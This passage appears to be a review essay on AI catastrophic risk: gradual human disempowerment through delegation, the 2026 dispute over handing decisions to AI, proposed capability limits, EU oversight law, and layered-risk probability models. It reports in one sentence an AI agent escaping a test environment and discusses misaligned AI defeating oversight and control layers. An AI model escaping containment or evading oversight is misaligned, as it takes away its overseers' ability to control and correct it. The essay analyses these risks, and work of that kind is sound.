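People might remain rich while losing their say over the economy. Or they might become poor, if companies run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe either way.

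*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. If AI stalled before it could do most of the remaining jobs, institutions would still need people, and much of the process by which people give up control would stop.

### When a company can no longer go back

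Suppose the wholesaler has sales of £1 billion a year, a profit of £20 million, and 100 buyers who order its stock. At first an AI suggests orders and the buyers decide. Then a rival lets its AI place orders directly, gets better prices, and charges shops less. The wholesaler does the same to keep its customers, and its buyers only watch. Later it dismisses 80 of them because its rivals have done so. Its suppliers then replace their sales staff with AI that changes prices every few minutes, too fast for a human buyer to follow. The wholesaler's profit stays at £20 million throughout, because competition forces it to pass its savings on to the shops.

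The table gives invented figures for what it would cost the wholesaler to return to human buyers at each stage.

| Stage | Cost in the first year | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests orders and buyers decide | £1 million | £1 million |
| AI places orders and buyers watch | £5 million | £5 million |
| The wholesaler has dismissed 80 buyers | £18 million | £10 million |
| Suppliers also use AI | £38 million | £30 million |

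To go back after dismissing its buyers, the wholesaler would have to spend £8 million on recruitment and training, £5 million a year on wages, and £5 million a year on worse prices. It would lose nearly a whole year's profit, but it would survive. Once the suppliers have changed, worse prices would cost it £25 million a year, and it would make a loss every year until it went bankrupt. The board has the same legal powers throughout, but going back becomes too costly at the last step, which other companies took.

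The figure for recruitment may also be too low. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills they think AI will soon make worthless. After ten years without anyone training as a buyer, there might not be 80 people to hire.

A company that couldn't go back to human negotiators alone could still do so if all the others did too. If a law made every wholesaler and supplier use human negotiators, none would lose customers to a domestic rival, and shops would pay somewhat more. But a government would have to be willing to pass the law, and foreign competitors wouldn't have to obey it.

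A ministry can face similar pressure even though it has no competitors. If people who claim benefits use AI to write ten times as many appeals, the ministry must hire many more officials or let an AI decide. If the appeals then grow to thousands of pages because everyone expects an AI to read them, officials can't go back to deciding them until claimants and courts change their habits too.

### Whether owners and voters could keep authority

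One reply is that people already have authority over institutions far more capable than they are. Shareholders don't need to understand how an oil company drills as long as they can replace its directors. Retired people also keep a lot of influence after employers stop needing their work, because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live in states that still need younger workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension themselves.

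Oil-rich states are a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Saudi Arabia charges its citizens no income tax and holds no national elections. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, provided people build them first. But Norway still needs its people's work, so we can't tell from its example what would happen if a state needed neither their work nor their taxes.

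Grace also finds hope in incentives. Society gets most people with bad motives to behave by making it in their interest, and it might do the same with AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from ours. An AI that depended on its owner for money and permissions would have a reason to serve her. But Grace expects such incentives to work on a narrower range of goals as AI becomes more capable. They would also weaken as owners came to depend on the AI.

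Others hope that aligned AI could strengthen human institutions. It could explain a budget to a voter, give a poor tenant good legal representation, or help a regulator read a company's records. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million flagged records, more than any human team could have finished. This made Anthropic's oversight more thorough but less independent of AI, because Anthropic relied on Claude for the result.

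Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning AI with each owner's instructions isn't enough. The wholesaler's AI did what the company wanted at every stage. An AI that served people's wider interests might have warned the industry that it would soon be unable to go back, and helped it agree on a limit. But a company that buys AI to cut its costs has little reason to pay for that advice, so voters and regulators would need capable AI of their own.

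The last reply is that a gradual process leaves time for correction. In 2016 Australia greatly expanded a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used a crude automated calculation to demand money back from people on benefits, many of whom owed nothing. The government abandoned the method in 2019 after a legal challenge and later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. Voters and courts took about three years to correct the mistake, and they could do so partly because officials still knew how to check a claim by hand.

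Gradual change may also give misleading signals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do them all. This can happen because people become more productive at the tasks AI can't yet do, until too little of that work is left. Someone who judged the danger by wages would be reassured until shortly before the collapse.

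Delegation has gone furthest in programming. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's staff now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, so going back to writing it by hand might cut their output to about an eighth. Its engineers can still read and reject what Claude writes, but a company racing its rivals would be very unlikely to give up AI and accept that loss.

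Few other occupations are close to this. In Epoch AI's test in November, none of six leading models met its standard for an employee. Most organisations could stop using AI tomorrow with some inconvenience. So these replies are fairly convincing about the present. Whether they stay convincing as AI improves depends on how much people keep in reserve, including trained staff and older ways of working.

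### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold this view.

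Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also suggested that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. But he said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start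 to finish. Amodei added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, partly to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's personal estimate, not based on a survey, that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support one. Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an AI developer who didn't want AI to rule but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and who feared extinction more than AI rule.

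Amodei distinguishes between AI governing and AI doing tasks, but this distinction leaves out whether people can still reverse their decisions. Letting cars drive themselves may save many lives, and a city can reverse the policy while people still have licences and cars still have steering wheels. A generation later, the city might be unable to undo it, even though nobody had asked an AI to govern. If thousands of industries each made a sensible choice like this, people could lose much of their influence over the economy without voting to give it up.

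Amodei's rivals haven't solved this problem either. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the wholesaler in the example would face the same pressure whichever company supplied its AI.

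Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says much of the industry quietly accepts that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said in a lecture, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He urged his audience to reject the idea. Expecting AI to take control can help make it happen, because a manager who expects every rival to delegate to AI has a reason to do it first.

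### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, as a way to keep people in control. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

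Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the safeguards are conditions a company could fail to meet, but nobody can judge this yet because the safeguards haven't been written down.

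OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Pachocki had proposed it eight days earlier as a measure developers could compare. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work on shared measures and agreed that people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. But he objected that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game. For example, a developer might omit from its training data the kind of text inspectors used for the measurement.

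He also argued that such a limit would push companies to use more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that this training has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit might therefore make models harder to trust while their scores stayed the same.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores have risen about half as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If leading models would otherwise gain 20 points a year, they might still gain about ten under the limit. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers would also have a strong reason to improve the rest of their training.

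Even a perfect measure would only partly address gradual disempowerment. A limit would give institutions more time by delaying the day when AI could do nearly all human work. But a company delegates a decision to AI as soon as AI can make it well and cheaply enough, and for many decisions AI could reach that point while still far below any limit on superintelligence.

Also on 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so for now the plan creates no duties for companies.

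### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

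The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, deciding on benefits, and running critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes or national security. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

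Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A company therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

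These laws protect individuals from particular bad decisions but do little about dependence that builds up across an economy. Ordering milk isn't a high-risk use, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the wholesaler. The article also doesn't require an organisation to keep enough staff to do the work without AI. A benefits office could dismiss most of its caseworkers and still comply, as long as a trained official could override and stop the system. A law aimed at gradual disempowerment might require such offices to work without AI for a week each year to show that they still can.

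## How much the three responses protect in combination

A capability ceiling, a balance between good and bad actors, and human control might together give strong protection even if each is unreliable, as long as a catastrophe can happen only when all three fail. Safety engineers often compare such protections to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

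### Multiplying the layers

Cappelen and colleagues use this idea to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity over the next few thousand years. Their four layers are technical limits, a ban, alignment and oversight, and do not include competitive balance.

They compare humanity's position to a game with four biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the game ends. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second coin, and so on. AI destroys humanity only if all four coins land tails, and the chance of that is

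P(limits fail) × P(ban fails) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability after the first applies only if the earlier layers have failed. The table gives their examples, which represent possible attitudes rather than the answers of real experts.

| | Limits work | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
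| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine in their estimates of the chance that each layer fails. These differences multiply, so their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

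Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who is 80% confident that limits or a ban will hold must still be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to bring the risk down to 5% (0.2 × 0.25). This is a good way to work out what an optimist has to believe, but 75% isn't obviously too confident. Someone who considers only the next fifty years could also reasonably be more confident in each layer, since small risks have less time to accumulate.

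If each of the three responses fails half the time, independently of the others, all three fail 12.5% of the time. Even then a catastrophe might not follow, because AI might turn out to be aligned or governments might have banned it. If each of those two layers also fails half the time, independently, all five fail about 3% of the time.

### When one cause defeats several layers

These low figures depend on the layers failing independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an event that would defeat all three responses at once. If each response still fails half the time overall, it must fail about 28.6% of the time when the event doesn't happen. The chance that all three fail is then

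0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286³ ≈ 0.32

or about 32% instead of 12.5%. Adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps.

| Chance of an event that defeats every layer | Three layers all fail | Ten layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A sudden jump in AI capability could weaken all three responses at once. If it took AI past the catastrophe threshold, limits would no longer keep capability low enough to protect people. Defenders would have had no time to prepare, and overseers would be relying on methods they had tested only on much weaker systems.

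Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among seven methods of aligning AI. They judged that very large or sudden gains in capability could defeat four of the seven, perhaps five. The three methods that are cheapest to use with today's models shared almost all their weaknesses. These judgements rest on theory, not experiments, and cover only alignment. But Dung and Mai draw a lesson that applies to any set of safeguards. A new safeguard that fails half the time halves the risk if it fails independently of the others, while a much more reliable one adds nothing if it fails whenever the existing ones do.

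Dependence can also lead people to choose the wrong numbers for the formula. Grossi (2025) points out in *What are the odds?* that people will probably use AI to oversee AI, as Anthropic did when it had Claude search its records for break-ins. Those methods won't work if alignment has failed. Suppose someone gives oversight a 50% chance of working, and half of that chance depends on aligned AI. If alignment fails, oversight has only a 25% chance of working, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% if a further share of oversight depends on a ban.

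The exact increases depend on how one divides the methods of oversight, and Grossi admits that treating the divisions as equally likely is controversial. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's formula also allows for dependence between layers, since it uses the probability that oversight works after alignment has failed. But someone who enters 50% for every layer has probably not considered that condition. Cappelen and colleagues accept that alignment and oversight face overlapping problems, because an AI in conflict with people is also harder to control. Competitive balance has the same weakness, since it usually relies on some AI systems staying loyal.

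### Routes with fewer layers

A balance between good and bad actors doesn't protect against a gradual loss of human influence, so only limits on AI or human control can help. If each fails half the time, independently of the other, both fail 25% of the time, and better defences against hackers or terrorists don't change that.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that even a ceiling would help much with slow harm. She uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis. Banks may reduce their cash reserves for years while the financial system still looks sound, until a shock brings it down. Many connected AI systems might weaken society in a similar way, even if none of them were very capable.

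In their reply to the commentaries on *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that this would not count as a technical plateau. By their definition, AI that could cause extinction over hundreds of years is already "extremely powerful". This keeps their argument consistent but makes a plateau less likely, because the limit on AI capabilities must be low enough to prevent slow harm as well as sudden attacks.

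### Where the responses conflict

A policy that strengthens one response can weaken another. Publishing a model's weights helps competitive balance, because any hospital or small country can use the model for defence, but nobody can then switch off every copy. If a few companies keep the best models to themselves, governments can monitor and shut down those models more easily. But everyone else depends on those companies, and fewer rivals can restrain a system that goes wrong.

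Suppose that publishing the weights cuts the chance that balance fails from 60% to 30%, but raises the chance that control fails from 30% to 60%. The chance that both fail is 18% either way. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic and Z.ai have done, might lower that chance by helping defence without giving up control straight away.

Confidence in a ceiling can also do harm if it leads governments to spend less on defence and oversight. In the earlier example, each of the three responses fails half the time. If a government relies on a ceiling and neglects the other two responses, so that those two each fail 80% of the time, the chance that all three fail rises from 12.5% to 32%. A government that was certain there was no ceiling, and kept the other two failure rates at 50%, would face a 25% chance of catastrophe.

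A ban can also weaken human control. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban, AI research loses its funding, and somebody eventually builds a powerful AI anyway. People would then have only outdated methods for controlling it. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. Governments could avoid much of this problem by continuing to fund safety research during a ban.

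Cappelen and colleagues describe a less obvious conflict, in which preventing an accident can make a ban less likely. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the safeguards and destroys humanity. They want campaigners to be ready to push for a ban after an accident, but they don't conclude that anyone should allow accidents.

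Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would use the victims as a means to an end. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, would rather use anger over lost jobs to build support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that such anger has usually delayed new machines rather than stopped them, as when English textile workers failed to keep them out in the nineteenth century. They also note that unrest in Europe would do little to stop development in the United States or China.

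### The burden of proof

Most critics of the case for catastrophe look for weak steps in it. Cappelen and colleagues think their method shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive. Rory Svarc argues that their argument against one of the survival stories is too weak.

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflicting goals don't imply destruction, because countries have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. Like Thorstad, Svarc doubts that an AI that wants some power will pursue it however much it harms people, and asks for a concrete account of how a conflict between people and AI would destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries are often peaceful because each fears what the other could do to it, and that people might pose no such threat to a superintelligence. They add that they never claimed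 alignment was very unlikely to succeed.

Even if Svarc were completely right, some risk would remain. If alignment had a 90% chance of working and the other three layers each had a 50% chance, the chance of destruction would be 1.25%, a fifth of the moderate optimist's figure.

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks neither side bears the burden of proof. That seems right, because when the evidence is thin, the choice of default position largely determines the conclusion. A gap in the argument for catastrophe, or in an account of how people survive, isn't enough to establish the opposite outcome.

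Dung also argues that the survival-story method tends to overestimate the risk, because its users may overlook some ways humanity could survive. The usual method, which adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity, tends to underestimate the risk, because its users may overlook some of those ways. He suggests using the survival-story method for an upper bound and the usual method for a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

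His main example of a neglected story is the multipolar outcome, in which rival AI systems restrain one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had counted this as a form of oversight but now accept it as a possible fifth story. They support it with a simple model in which a superintelligence has a 40% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 40% of them will be aligned, and if the systems bargain, humanity survives with the aligned systems' share of the world's resources. But this advantage could disappear if the systems fight, if the misaligned ones can easily kill people anyway, or if making an AI safe also makes it weaker.

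A fifth layer that worked half the time would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. Adding it would require removing rival AI systems from the figure for oversight, to avoid counting their protection twice.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their estimate is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but a friend who doesn't come will probably have one of the reasons on it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from experience why friends miss parties, but have never seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

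### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Grossi doubts that anyone can quantify how much protection the stories nobody has thought of would add. The moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to about 3.1% if they count as one extra layer with a 50% chance of working, but to 0.39% if they count as four such layers. We have no basis for choosing between these, so he thinks there may be no sensible number, or even range, for the overall risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly warns that experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them, which makes it hard to use such analyses to choose between policies.

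*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and whoever makes it is implicitly judging that the risk is low enough.

Very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The strong optimist's figure is one in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 11 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake.

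A single number can also hide how uncertain someone is. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when people multiply very uncertain probabilities. Suppose someone thinks each of the four layers is equally likely to be 90% or 10% reliable, which averages 50%. In 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the chance of destruction is below 1%, but in one it is 66%, and the average is 6.25%. This person could truthfully say either that the risk is probably below 1% or that it averages about 6%. The average matters more for deciding how much to spend on safety, because nobody knows which combination is real.

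Dependence between the layers also matters. If the same person thinks the four layers are either all 90% reliable or all 10% reliable, the average risk is about 33%, even though their opinion of each layer on its own hasn't changed.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

People's opinions of the different layers seem to be correlated. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Those who thought catastrophic risks were overstated were also more likely to think that AI systems would be tools without goals and that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Only about one in ten of the experts Field invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

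*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 paper revised in September 2026, looks for the sources of such differences in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. Koçak and colleagues had two language models separately extract each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and found direct disagreement in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs.

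For each pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Average share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, and relatively few concerned values. Speakers often leave their values unstated, which could make these disagreements look rarer than they are. Koçak and colleagues answer that their method also tries to recover unstated premises. They add that a separate project, in which experts with opposing views worked together for months, reached a similar conclusion.

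The study covers only one podcast, whose host chooses the guests, and it relies heavily on language models. Two doctoral students accepted without reservation 196 of 200 arguments the models had extracted. But they checked the same thirty summaries they had used to assess an earlier version, and they did not check how well the models classified disagreements.

One of the comparisons sets LeCun, who expects good AI systems to restrain bad ones, against the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. Koçak and colleagues find three root disagreements between them:

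- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AI systems could make failures recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance

If LeCun is right that AI will progress gradually, defenders have time to prepare and overseers can learn from small failures. If he is wrong, both protections weaken together, as in the example of a sudden jump. Researchers can partly test this forecast by measuring how fast AI improves. The disagreement about recovery is harder to settle, because surviving small failures doesn't show whether people would recover from a much larger one.
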